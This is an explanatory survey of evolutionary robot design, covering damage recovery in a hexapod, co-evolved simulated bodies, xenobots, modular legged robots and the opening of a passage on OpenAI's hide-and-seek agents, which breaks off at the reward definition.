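| Gait | Use of the missing leg | Simulated speed | After trial 1 | After trial 2 | After trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
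| A | heavy | 0.36 | 0.10 (tested) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A2 | heavy | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | moderate | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 (tested) | 0.16 |
| B2 | moderate | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| C | slight | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 (tested) |

Before trial 1, all the predictions are equally uncertain, so the robot tries A, the fastest gait in simulation. It reaches only 0.10, which is 0.26 less than predicted. The program lowers its prediction for A2 by three quarters of that difference, from 0.35 to 0.15, so the robot doesn't waste a trial on it.

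**Trial 2.** B now has the highest predicted speed but reaches only half of it. The program lowers its prediction for B2 as well. The best measured speed so far is 0.16, well below 90% of the 0.26 predicted for C, so the search continues.

**Trial 3.** C reaches 0.21. No other gait has a higher prediction, so the robot stops searching and walks with C.

In simulation, C was the slowest of the five, so an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that kept only the fastest gaits would probably have discarded it. The robot also never identifies which leg is missing. In the team's own example with this damage, the map at first predicted high speeds over large areas, but most of these areas disappeared during the tests. Some of the fast gaits that remained hardly relied on the missing leg.

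### Damage conditions and recovery times

Cully and colleagues tested the real hexapod in six conditions, 40 times each, using eight independently evolved maps. For comparison, they ran a standard hand-designed gait in which the robot always stands on three legs while it moves the other three.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median speed after the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
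| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With one damaged leg, the robot walked about as fast as it had with the hand-designed gait when intact. However, a fixed gait that needs all six legs is a weak baseline for a damaged robot. In a more informative comparison, run in simulation, ordinary Bayesian optimisation over the 36 original numbers found no working gait without the map.

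Each trial took about eight seconds, including five seconds of walking. In the four damage conditions, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. The recovery time given in the paper's summary, less than two minutes, is true of a typical run, but the slowest 5% took more than 134 seconds. The undamaged robot needed a median of three trials and 24 seconds to find a good gait, and those trials dealt only with errors in the simulator. The program corrects the predicted speed in the same way whether the prediction was wrong because of damage or because of the simulator.

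The robot measured its own speed with a depth camera. When the robot flipped over, the camera software sometimes reported that it had moved several metres forward, so a search for the fastest gait would have selected gaits that overturned the robot. The team prevented this by counting any distance below zero or above two metres as zero.

In simulation, the method still worked when the researchers described each gait with six measurements picked at random from a list of 63. It also helped the simulated robot adapt to slopes, although they had built the map on flat ground.

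The team then used the method on a robot arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. They damaged the arm in 14 ways, for example by jamming a joint at 45 degrees, and ran 15 tests for each. The arm got within 5 cm of the bin's centre every time in 12 of the 14 conditions, but in only 60% and 80% of tests in the other two. For those two, the map did not contain the movements that would have worked, because they were too unlike the intact arm's.

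## Simulated animals whose bodies evolve while they learn

Damage left Cully's hexapod with gaits that no longer suited its body. Any mutation to a body can cause the same problem, because the parent's controller may not work on the child. Karl Sims's creatures inherited a controller along with a body. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), Gupta, Savarese and colleagues instead let evolution change only the body, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy from scratch for each new body.

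### Tree-shaped bodies and small tournaments

Each simulated animal has a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, which motorised hinges join into a tree. Gupta and colleagues limited each property to a short list of values, which avoids training bodies that are almost identical. A limb, for example, is 20, 30 or 40 cm long. A mutation can add or remove limbs, or change the properties of limbs and joints. Bodies always stay symmetrical, which makes it easier to balance side to side. Even so, there are about $10^{18}$ possible bodies.

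A run starts with 576 random bodies. Reinforcement learning trains each for 5 million steps, and its average reward near the end of training becomes its fitness. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Pick four bodies at random and make the fittest one the parent.
2. Copy the parent's body with a mutation.
3. Train the child for 5 million steps, starting from a random network.
4. Add the child to the population and remove the oldest body.

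The computer ran 288 of these tournaments at once, and none had to wait for the others to finish. A run trained about 4,000 bodies for a total of 20 billion steps in under 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

Selection is weak in this scheme. A body enters about four tournaments before newer ones replace it. The best body in the population wins all four, while a body of middling rank wins each with a probability of $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight, and so leaves about half a child on average. As a result, 15 to 20 family lines typically survive in each run. Removing the oldest body also prevents one lucky training run from keeping a poor design in the population indefinitely.

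The researchers carried out three runs in each of three environments:

- flat ground
- rough ground with random hills, 20 cm steps and rubble
- rough ground across which the animal has to move a small box to a target

In the first two, evolution selected for forward speed alone. A trial ended if the head dropped below half its starting height. Without this rule, almost all the animals immediately fell down and moved like snakes.

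The population's average fitness roughly tripled in the first two environments and doubled in the third. The evolved animals had two, three or four legs, with or without arms. Some on flat ground ran by repeatedly falling forward and catching themselves with a single limb. Those on rough ground often used a symmetrical pair of limbs to catch themselves, and the box-movers grew pincer-like arms that reached forward. The policies received the exact shape of the nearby ground and the exact position of the box, which a real robot would have to work out from its sensors.

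### Harder environments produce better learners

Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new policies for them on eight other tasks. Four tested agility: running back and forth, reaching a random point, weaving through obstacles and exploring. Two tested stability: climbing out of a hilly bowl and climbing a slope. The last two were pushing a box uphill and moving a ball to a target.

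Bodies that evolved to move boxes did better than bodies that evolved on flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies that evolved on rough ground without a box beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six agility and stability tasks, but were no better at moving objects. When the researchers cut training from 5 million steps to 1 million, both groups' advantage grew.

Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since an animal with pincers should be good at pushing boxes. But the box-movers also did better on tasks without objects, which is stronger evidence that their bodies were better in general. Still, the evidence is limited, because the 50 training runs per environment in each comparison come from only ten bodies, some of which may be close relatives.

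### A Baldwin effect in bodies

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a way for learned behaviour to become instinctive over many generations. If learning takes a lot of time or other resources, selection favours offspring born with traits that help them learn faster, even though parents do not pass on what they have learned.

The same can happen with bodies. Suppose an animal needs 4 million of its 5 million training steps to learn to run at 1 m/s, because it keeps tipping over. A mutation gives its child a second front limb. The child starts with a random network, so it inherits nothing its parent learned, but it tips over less and reaches 1 m/s after 2 million steps. Over the remaining 3 million, it improves to 1.5 m/s. Selection is based only on final speed, so it favours the child, whose body lets it learn to run earlier in training than its parent did.

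Gupta and colleagues found that, among the ancestors of the 100 best animals in each environment, the time needed to reach a fixed level of fitness halved within ten generations. In one family line on flat ground, the eighth-generation body ended with twice the fitness of the first and matched the first's final fitness in a fifth of the time. The team calls this a strong form of the Baldwin effect because the fitness function did not reward fast learning.

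Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* that the training limit indirectly rewarded fast learning. If animals are still improving when training stops, their scores depend partly on how quickly they learn. Gupta and colleagues say their learning curves had largely levelled off by 5 million steps, but Song and colleagues say the published curves were still clearly rising.

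Song's team describes a learning curve with two numbers:

$$f(C) = A \tanh\left(\alpha\,\frac{C}{C^{*}}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the amount of training, $C^{*}$ is an amount large enough for learning to level off, $A$ is the highest score the body can reach, and $\alpha$ is how quickly the body approaches that score. The table compares two invented bodies, with $C^{*}$ set to 3,000 rounds of training.

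| Rounds of training | Fast learner ($A = 6$, $\alpha = 4$) | Slow learner ($A = 10$, $\alpha = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 3,000 | 6.0 | 9.1 |

An evolutionary algorithm that stops training at 1,000 rounds, a common choice, keeps the wrong body.

To see whether this happens in practice, Song and colleagues evolved two-dimensional soft robots, made of up to 25 square blocks, to carry a box, push a box or cross a soft bridge. Among the best box-carriers, learning speed and highest achievable score were almost unrelated. When the team stopped training early, the survivors learned faster with each generation, but with 3,000 rounds of training, their learning speed stayed about the same. They conclude that the Baldwin effect in bodies is a by-product of stopping training too soon.

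However, they did not repeat the 2021 experiment with longer training, and the two studies measure different things. Gupta's team timed how long animals took to reach a fixed score. An animal with a higher ceiling passes that score sooner, even if it approaches its own ceiling no faster. If two bodies share the same $\alpha$ and the second has twice the ceiling, then under the formula the second reaches 95% of the first one's ceiling in 28% of the time the first takes. The halving that Gupta's team found could therefore come from higher ceilings, faster learning or both. Behaviour did appear earlier in the descendants, but the study does not establish that evolution favours fast learning for its own sake.

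### Do stability and efficiency explain it?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that evolution found bodies whose physics reduces what the controller has to do. Such bodies should be stable and waste little energy, so the team measured both.

An animal counted as stable if its head stayed above half its starting height for 400 steps with no control. The share of stable bodies rose over the generations in all three environments, and was higher on rough ground. But training trials ended when the head fell below this same height, so the training rules favoured stable bodies by giving them more time to collect reward.

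For energy, the team defined the cost of work as

$$\text{COW} = \frac{E}{M g r}$$

where $E$ is the sum of the joint torques, $M$ the animal's mass, $g$ gravity and $r$ the reward. This cost fell over the generations, and animals with a lower cost scored higher and learned faster. The animals also became heavier, so the saving did not come from lighter limbs.

The cost is calculated by dividing by the reward, so if two animals have the same mass and use the same torque, but one earns twice the reward, its cost is half as high. Some of the link between low cost and high fitness is therefore built into the definition. Song and colleagues found that soft robots with a lower cost also approached their own maximum score faster. This is somewhat better evidence, because learning speed was almost unrelated to the final score among their best robots. Neither study changed a body's stability or efficiency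 while holding everything else constant, so the explanation remains plausible but untested.

### Why search settles on familiar bodies

Co-design contains one search inside another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$\omega^{*} = \arg\max_{\omega} R(\pi^{*}_{\omega}, \omega), \qquad \pi^{*}_{\omega} = \arg\max_{\pi} R(\pi, \omega)$$

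where $\omega$ is a body, $\pi$ a policy and $R$ the resulting score. A body's worth is its score with the best policy for it, and finding that policy takes a full training run.

It takes less computation to let a child inherit its parent's controller, but the child is then judged with a controller that fits a different body. Suppose a body with a well-trained controller scores 3. Changing one block gives a body that could score 4 with its own controller but scores only 1 with the inherited one. The search discards the new body and keeps improving the old one's controller, which makes the old body's score even harder for the next new body to beat. Researchers call this premature convergence, because the search stops changing the body long before it has found a good one.

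In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) trained controllers for all 1,305,840 usable soft robots that fit in a three-by-three grid. They then ran each of three evolutionary algorithms 100 times on the same set of bodies. A result counted as near-optimal if it lay in the top 30% of the range of scores, which only 308 bodies reached.

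| Algorithm | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended one block away from a better body |
|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation, which shields young candidates from older ones | 17 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Morphological innovation protection, which shields newly changed bodies | 13 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

When Mertan and Cheney instead gave evolution each body's true worth, it consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. The search over bodies was therefore easy, and misjudging new bodies had made it fail. The algorithm designed to protect new bodies found near-optimal ones least often, although it found the single best robot.

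Mertan and Cheney also found a possible benefit of changing body and controller together. For two of the five best bodies, a controller trained only on the finished body was very unlikely to perform as well as the one that had evolved through a series of earlier bodies. The earlier bodies may have acted as a curriculum. But the researchers acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair, because it compares the best results of 300 evolutionary runs with ten training runs per body.

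### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

The direct remedy is to give every new body time to learn. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (Luo, Stuurman and colleagues, 2022) found that, in simulated modular robots, a learning period after birth greatly improved performance and reduced the number of generations needed. The difficulty is that training every new body takes a lot of computation.

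Song and colleagues' method, AdaControl, adds training only when selection seems biased towards fast learners. It trains every body in the population for 500 rounds, provisionally picks the survivors and compares their average learning speed with the population's. If the survivors are more than 10% faster, it trains every body for another 100 rounds and checks again. The method used 65 to 81% less training than running the full 3,000 rounds and found bodies about as good. The team chose the 10% threshold on the same three tasks, so the reduction may be smaller on other tasks.

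Another approach is to share one controller among many bodies. Strgar and Kriegman (2025), in *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, trained a single network on more than 10 million soft bodies before evolution began. Their simulator calculates how each network parameter affects the result, which makes training much faster than trial and error. The population converged on near-copies of bodies that were easy for the network to steer, both when they trained it from scratch during evolution and when they used the pretrained network unchanged. Diversity grew only when they briefly retrained the network on the current population in every generation, starting each time from the pretrained version.

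Jeon, Eftekhar and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms*, train one policy for each cluster of similar bodies. They report cutting the simulation from 20 billion steps to 4.6 billion while searching a space of designs about 780 times larger. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Body and Brain*, feed the same short list of numbers to the network that designs the body and the network that controls it, so changing the list alters both. Across twelve design spaces, their method scored 69% higher on average than earlier methods and converged 2.5 times as fast.

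In *LACE-CRAFT*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose changes to a robot's body and reward. In four separate roles, the model analyses the current robot's scores and recorded movements, suggests a new body, writes a new reward, and combines the suggestions into six candidates. Each candidate inherits the current policy but gets a new critic, because the old critic's estimates apply to the old body and reward. After a full period of training, the candidates compete with the current robot, which has trained for just as long, so a new body cannot win simply because its policy has had more practice.

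The team compared its method with Debate2Create, which also uses language models to propose bodies and rewards but trains every policy from scratch. Both methods tried 30 new designs per task. Each score is the robot's distance from its starting point, added up over a trial.

| Simulated robot | Original body and reward | Debate2Create | LACE-CRAFT | LACE-CRAFT without inherited policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
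| Ant | 27,363 | 33,045 | 63,397 | 54,806 |
| HalfCheetah | 18,344 | 20,072 | 27,456 | 25,147 |
| Hopper | 4,378 | 6,195 | 7,126 | 6,600 |
| Swimmer | 898 | 6,637 | 9,733 | 4,279 |
| Walker2D | 10,114 | 17,362 | 18,467 | 10,919 |

Without inherited policies, the method did worse than Debate2Create on Swimmer and Walker2D, so inheritance seems to matter most there. But Wen and colleagues measured only how much the finished policies' scores varied, not how much results varied from one search to another, so a lucky search could account for some of the differences. Inheritance also works only because the method changes the limbs' shape and never their number or connections.

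### When changing the body is worth the cost

Wen and colleagues' record of the Ant search shows roughly how much of the improvement came from new bodies and how much from continued training. In the second round, a new body scored 54,646, while continued training of the old one reached 40,342. In the next two rounds, continued training beat every new body and raised the score to 64,253. The fifth round brought no improvement.

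In *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a two-joint arm that had to reach targets among obstacles. They compared evolving the controller alone with co-design, which also evolved the lengths of the arm's two segments. In one example, co-design levelled off after 20 to 30 generations, while evolving the controller alone took about 100 and left a larger error. Across many targets, co-design helped most near obstacles and at the edge of the arm's reach. In open space, the two methods did about equally well, and in a few places evolving the controller alone was better.

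Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend co-design when the existing body suits the task badly. Their experiment probably understates the value of co-design in such cases, because they placed every target within reach of the original arm and so did not test it on targets it was too short to reach, a problem that training cannot fix.

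## Evolved robots that were built, from printed crawlers to legged modules

The evolving bodies in the previous section existed only in simulators. A body meant for the real world must also be possible to build, and it must move on a real surface roughly as it did in simulation. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack, then at Brandeis University, were the first to connect an evolutionary algorithm to an automatic way of building the bodies it evolved.

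### Printed crawlers

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved machines made of bars with ball joints at their ends. A small neural network lengthened and shortened some of the bars. The machines had no sensors, so the network could only repeat a pattern.

Each run began with 200 machines that had no bars or neurons. The program repeatedly picked a machine, favouring the fitter ones, copied it with at least one mutation, and replaced another machine, chosen at random, with the copy. A mutation could change the length of a bar, add or remove one, split one in two, or connect a neuron to a bar. Fitness was the distance the machine's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its network. No machine could move until a network with a changing output happened to connect to a bar, so the first movement usually took several tens of generations.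 A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated trials.

The simulator allowed only slow movement, so the machines could crawl but not jump. In each cycle it changed the length of the driven bars by at most 1 cm, then shifted the joints until the machine settled into a balanced position. It also did not track velocity, so it could not have produced the free energy that Sims's swimmers gained from fast twitching.

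To build a machine, another program turned its points and lines into solid parts with sockets and room for motors. A 3D printer then made the whole body in one piece, with each ball already inside its socket, in 12 to 22 hours. Apart from setting up the simulation, people only had to snap in the motors. Lipson and Pollack built three machines and compared the distances they covered:

| Machine | Simulated distance | Real distance, adjusted for the smaller size | Real as a share of simulated |
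|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |

Lipson and Pollack write that the machines "faithfully reproduced" their simulated behaviour. Each machine did move by the same mechanism as in simulation, but the distances did not match. The tetrahedron was the slowest of the three in simulation and the fastest in reality. Building only the fastest simulated design would have produced a robot that travelled about 60% as far as the tetrahedron. Lipson and Pollack blame the simulator's friction model, because the limbs of the other two machines slipped. Three machines are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if selection favours designs that benefit from the simulator's errors.

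Some of the evolved machines were symmetrical, although the program did not require it. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical machines are more likely to travel in a straight line and so cover more ground. They also noticed that running the program on several processors at once accidentally favoured simple machines, which finished their trials sooner and so reproduced more often than complex ones.

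Lipson and Pollack expected that evolution would eventually have to take account of how the robots performed in reality, which their own system did not do.

### Robots made of frog cells

Xenobots are clumps of living cells from the African clawed frog, less than a millimetre long, that people cut into shapes designed by an evolutionary algorithm. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) simulated them as bodies built from small soft cubes, using passive cubes for skin and cubes that swelled and shrank twice a second for heart muscle. They ran the algorithm 100 times from different random populations, selecting for the distance covered in ten seconds.

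The first xenobot designs were fast in simulation but useless as plans for real ones. The team had simulated them on dry land and let evolution fine-tune the timing of each muscle cube. The winners bounded along and spent 47% of the time in the air. Real xenobots sink to the bottom of a dish of water and always touch it, and the builders could not set the timing of individual heart cells.

The team therefore changed the simulation to approximate water, weakening gravity and adding drag. They also gave each muscle cube a random timing that mutations could not alter, so evolution could improve only the shape and the placement of the muscle. The new designs touched the ground 93% of the time. The approach resembles Jakobi's method of making the parts a simulation cannot get right unreliable, and Kriegman's team cite his work.

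The best design from each run then had to pass two filters. In the robustness filter, the program disturbed the muscle timing again and ranked the designs by how well they still moved. The build filter removed designs with notches narrower than a tenth of a millimetre, because living tissue closes small gaps. It also removed designs that were more than half muscle, because that much muscle uses a lot of energy and leaves no room for other kinds of cell.

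To build a design, biologists at Tufts University took stem cells from frog embryos, let them clump together and shaped the clump with fine forceps and a hot wire. They added tissue that would grow into heart muscle. They also altered the cells to stop them growing cilia, the tiny beating hairs that such tissue can use to swim. The simulator did not model cilia, and if the cells had grown them, the team could not have told whether the designed muscle caused the movement.

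The main comparison used six xenobots built to one design. Over 27 runs, their direction of movement matched the simulated direction more closely than chance would explain. When the team turned the design upside down, it covered much less distance, both in simulation and in the dish. This is a good control because the cells and the amount of muscle stayed the same, so the shape must have mattered. But the simulated runs lasted one minute and the real ones ten, and the published comparison is about direction and the effect of turning over, so it does not show that the simulator predicted speed.

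The real tissue had one advantage over the simulated tissue, because heart cells signal to one another and began to contract together, which helped the xenobots move. The simulation had treated the timing of contractions as random.

Other simulated behaviour was only partly reproduced. Some designs evolved a hole through the middle, which reduced drag. In a later run, the team turned the hole into a pouch for carrying an object. They built a xenobot with such a hole but gave it no muscle, so the carrying happened only in simulation. Physical xenobots did push loose particles into piles, as the simulated ones had.

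In 2021 the team used this piling behaviour for a kind of reproduction. If the loose particles are frog stem cells, a large enough pile can grow into a new moving clump. With ordinary round parents, this stopped after one generation in four of five trials. The team then used a supercomputer to search for a better parent shape, and after months of computing it found a ball with a single wedge-shaped mouth, like Pac-Man. According to the Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, parents built in this shape led to four generations of descendants. The offspring were round and had no mouth, so the algorithm had designed only the first generation.

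### A walking robot designed in ten attempts

In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) calculated which changes would improve a design, instead of trying random ones. Their program took ten attempts and less than 30 seconds on a laptop to turn a random block that could not move into a design that walked.

The program starts with a flat rectangle of soft material, 20 by 14 cm, and scatters 64 round holes and 64 round patches of muscle over it. It can adjust the position and size of each hole and the position of each muscle patch, which makes 320 numbers in all. It simulates about one second of movement, then works backwards through every step to calculate how a small change in each number would have affected the robot's speed. It changes all the numbers a little in the direction that raises the speed and simulates the new design. Engineers also use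 this method, called gradient descent, to train neural networks.

This works only if small changes to the design have small effects, and a hole is a problem because material is either there or not. The team therefore gave the holes soft edges. A particle of material at distance $d$ from the centre of a hole of radius $r$ has the mass

$$m = \left(\frac{d}{r}\right)^2$$

in kilograms, and outside every hole the mass is 1. Halfway between the centre and the edge, the mass is 0.25. If the hole shifts slightly, so that the particle is now at 60% of the radius, the mass rises smoothly to 0.36. The program removes a particle completely once its mass falls below 0.1, which happens in roughly the inner third of the radius. When the team tried to adjust the particles directly, without holes, the robot's shape did not change at all.

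In 100 runs from different random starting points, the average final speed was 0.45 body lengths per second. The program reached 0.31 when it could change only the shape, with the muscles fixed at random, and 0.08 when it could change only the muscles. The full method consistently produced two or three legs slanting backwards, with muscle along their front edges, although legs were not part of the score. Legs did not appear when the muscles were fixed.

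The team built the final design from the first run out of silicone, at a quarter of the simulated size, and pumped air into hollows that served as muscles. They sharpened the soft edges of the simulated holes because silicone cannot fade out gradually. They dusted the robot and floor with cornstarch to match the simulator's friction, and placed rails on both sides to keep the robot straight. In a one-minute test, it moved significantly further than a silicone copy of the random starting design, which hardly moved.

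This shows that the improvement carried over to the real robot, but the team helped by adjusting the real floor to suit the simulation, which Lipson and Pollack did not do for their machines. The test also provides little evidence about the predicted speed, because the simulated muscles contracted about six times a second and the real ones twice. Kriegman, who led the work, said in Scientific American's *AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs* that the team was excited about the robot "just moving in the right direction and moving at all". Lipson, who was not involved, called the method a huge step forward but said that many questions remained.

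One of those questions is how far the method can go. Gradient descent makes only local improvements, so it can settle on a mediocre design. The robot also had no real controller, because all its muscles contracted in the same rhythm whatever happened. The scholar Katherine Hayles told the magazine that the real breakthrough would come from developing a neural network and a body together.

### Legs that are robots themselves

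Xenobots' formal name, reconfigurable organisms, also links them to machines built from standard parts. It alludes to modular robots, whose units can be detached and rearranged, according to *Biological Robots*, an article by xenobot researchers. Kriegman's group at Northwestern University has since designed its own modular robots, called legged metamachines. Yu, Matthews and colleagues first described them in a 2025 preprint, *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026.

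Each module consists of two rods joined at a sphere and is 62 cm long when stretched out. The sphere holds a battery, a circuit board and one motor, which turns the rods around a single axis. Even alone, a module can roll forward, turn on the spot and jump. The team trained policies for rolling and turning, but jumping needed none because random motor commands were enough to launch the module into the air.

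Standard modules solve the problem of manufacture in advance, since anyone with enough modules can assemble any design whose parts don't collide. They still allow a large variety of bodies. A module has 18 places, called docks, where another can attach, and each connection can have three orientations. That gives

$$18 \times 18 \times 3 = 972$$

ways to connect two modules. In 144 of these the rods would collide, which leaves 828. Because the modules are identical, swapping them usually gives the same body, so most bodies appear twice in this count. The exceptions are the 42 possible connections that use the same dock on both modules, which appear only once. The number of different bodies is therefore

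$$\frac{828 + 42}{2} = 435$$

For larger bodies, Yu and colleagues estimate the number as $864^{N-1}/N$, where $N$ is the number of modules. The formula gives 432 for two modules (close to the exact count), about 249,000 for three, and about 100 billion for five.

### Searching a hundred billion bodies

A list of connections is awkward to search, because changing one entry can move a leg to the other end of the robot. The team therefore generated 500,000 random bodies of two to five modules and trained two neural networks on them. One, the encoder, compresses a body's description into eight numbers, and the other, the decoder, turns those numbers back into a body. Small changes in the numbers tend to produce fairly similar bodies.

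To test a body, the program first tries 4,096 random starting poses with simple back-and-forth motor commands and keeps the best pose. It then trains a policy for that body from scratch by reinforcement learning and uses the reward near the end of training as the body's score. This avoids judging a new body with a controller suited to a different one, but it requires a full training run for every candidate.

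The main term of the reward is

$$r = e^{-(0.6 - v)^2/0.15}$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second. It is 1 at 0.6 m/s, 0.55 at half that speed and 0.09 for a robot standing still. A body that could run much faster than 0.6 m/s gains nothing by doing so, so the search was for bodies that walk steadily at a set speed and not for the fastest possible ones. Smaller terms penalise turning off course, violent joint movements and letting the spheres touch the ground.

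With training runs this long, the choice of the next body matters. The program used Bayesian optimisation, the method by which Cully's damaged hexapod chose its next gait. It next trains the body whose eight-number code has the highest expected improvement:

$$\text{EI}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\ f(z) - f_{\text{best}}\big)\right]$$

Here $f(z)$ is the unknown score of the body with code $z$, and $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best score found so far. Suppose the best score is 10. The program predicts 10.2 for body A, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 9.5 for body B, with an uncertainty of 2. The expected improvement is 0.20 for A and 0.57 for B, so the program trains B next. B will probably score below 10, but it might score much higher, while A is unlikely to beat 10 by more than a few tenths.

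Yu and colleagues tested whether the eight-number code helped by running six searches with it and six on the full list of connections. The searches with the code found significantly better bodies on average. But the code cannot represent every body. When the team put their own hand-designed four-legged robot through the code, it came out with an extra spine module and a single hind leg.

### Evolution or optimisation?

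In *These robots are born to run — and never die*, Northwestern University's press office describes the search differently, as an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best performers, discarded the weak and bred new designs by combining or mutating them. It quotes Kriegman as saying that the team simulated "the Darwinian process of mutation and selection".

The paper's account is the accurate one. Its revised manuscript of February 2026, which has the same title as the published study, describes Bayesian optimisation, as the 2025 preprint did, and mentions neither breeding nor mutation. The bodies that trained the encoder came from random sampling, and every later candidate came from a statistical prediction. These robots "evolved" only in the loose sense that the program tested many bodies and used the results to choose new ones. Lipson and Pollack's machines and the xenobots evolved in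 the strict sense, but the silicone walker and the metamachines did not.

The team built three of the bodies the computer found, with three, four and five modules. For the three-module body, they had restricted the search to tall poses with legs in matching pairs, a restriction inspired by animals. They also built the five-module, four-legged robot that people had designed. In simulation, all 12 searches found bodies that scored higher than the human-designed robot.

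### From the simulator to grass and gravel

For the single module, the team randomised properties including total mass (by up to 30% either way), rod length, friction and the strength of the motor's response. For the assembled machines, they varied friction and mass in two phases. The first phase used a narrow range of masses and ground with good grip, and the second used a wider range of masses and more slippery ground.

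Each module has a processor capable of running a policy, but the team found it more convenient to run the policies on a separate computer, which exchanged data with the modules over Wi-Fi and sent new commands 20 times a second. To imitate the resulting delay, the simulator chose at random at each step, with equal odds, whether to carry out the newest command or the one before it. This is a crude model of a wireless network, but it stops a policy from relying on exact timing.

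On a flat floor, the three computer-designed machines ranked in the same order of speed in simulation and in reality, with the three-module machine fastest and the five-module one slowest. This result is better for choosing a design than Lipson and Pollack's, whose slowest machine in simulation was the fastest in reality. Still, three robots would match the predicted order by chance one time in six.

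Outdoors, the team filmed the machines on many surfaces without retraining them:

| Ground | Surfaces crossed by the assembled machines |
|---|---|
| Loose or soft | Sand, mud, gravel, mulch, fallen leaves |
| Uneven | Tree roots, bricks |
| Vegetation | Grass |
| Hard | Concrete |

On uneven or soft ground, a single module sometimes came to rest in a position from which its policy could not start rolling. The team added a simple rule that if the module detects it is stuck, it moves its joint to a random angle and tries again. Once it is rolling, its momentum keeps it going.

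The machines also learned manoeuvres that most modular robots are too weak for. One five-module machine jumped and turned 66 degrees in mid-air, and it got back on its feet after someone flipped it over with a plank. All four machines learned both manoeuvres. The policies used only the modules' own motion sensors and joint measurements.

### Walking with missing limbs

The team used the hand-designed four-legged robot to study damage, so these results do not depend on the search for bodies. They first trained separate policies in simulation for the intact robot and for robots that had lost one leg, both hind legs, or everything except a single module. They recorded about 360 million steps of these policies. Then they trained one large network, a transformer of the kind used in language models, to predict the right motor commands from the last 60 steps (about three seconds) of sensor readings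 and actions.

This transformer receives no signal showing which modules are still attached. It keeps sending commands to all five and has to infer the damage from how the remaining ones respond. If a leg is gone, for example, the body tilts differently after a command that would normally have lifted it. The transformer changes its commands as it walks, whereas Cully's hexapod had to stop after an injury and test several gaits, which typically took about a minute. However, the transformer learned from policies trained for particular kinds of damage, while the hexapod's map came from an intact robot.

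On the undamaged robot, the distances covered with the new policy and the original one did not differ significantly, so tolerance of damage did not measurably impair ordinary walking. The team then removed one hind leg, both hind legs, and finally all but one module, cutting at places that had not occurred in training. In each case, the new policy moved the real robot further forward than the original one did. This comparison favours the new policy, since the original had trained only on an intact body. A comparison with policies trained for each injury would show how much speed is lost by using a single network for all of them.

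Northwestern's announcement goes further and says that a severed leg can roll back to the other modules and rejoin them. A module can roll by itself, at least on suitable ground, but a person has to fasten the leg back on because the docks are held together with nuts and bolts.

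## Hide-and-seek agents that learned to use tools

In most of the cases so far, people chose the task and controlled any increase in its difficulty. Competition can also make a task harder, because when one side improves, the other faces a stronger opponent. Sims's creatures competed for a cube in this way in 1994. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used competition on a far larger scale in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which two simulated teams played nearly 500 million games of hide-and-seek. The agents learned to build shelters, climb over walls with ramps and ride on boxes, although they got no direct reward for using objects.

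### The arena and the rules

The game takes place in a square arena simulated in MuJoCo. The arena contains randomly placed walls and rooms, which are fixed, and boxes and ramps that the agents can move. The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp. Each team has one to three agents, and a game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 steps, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

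An agent moves by applying a force to itself along the floor, and it can turn. It can grab an object in front of it, or lock the object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. The simulator gives it the exact positions and speeds of objects and other agents rather than camera images, but only for those in its line of sight and within a cone in front of it. Range sensors measure the distance to its surroundings. Each agent acts on its own observations and memory. As with OpenAI's cube policy, the critic used in training also receives privileged information, here about things the agent cannot see.

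After the preparation phase, the reward at each step is

$$r_{\text{hiders}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if every hider is hidden} \\ -1 & \text{if a seeker sees any hider} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{seekers}} = -\,r_{\text{hiders}}$$

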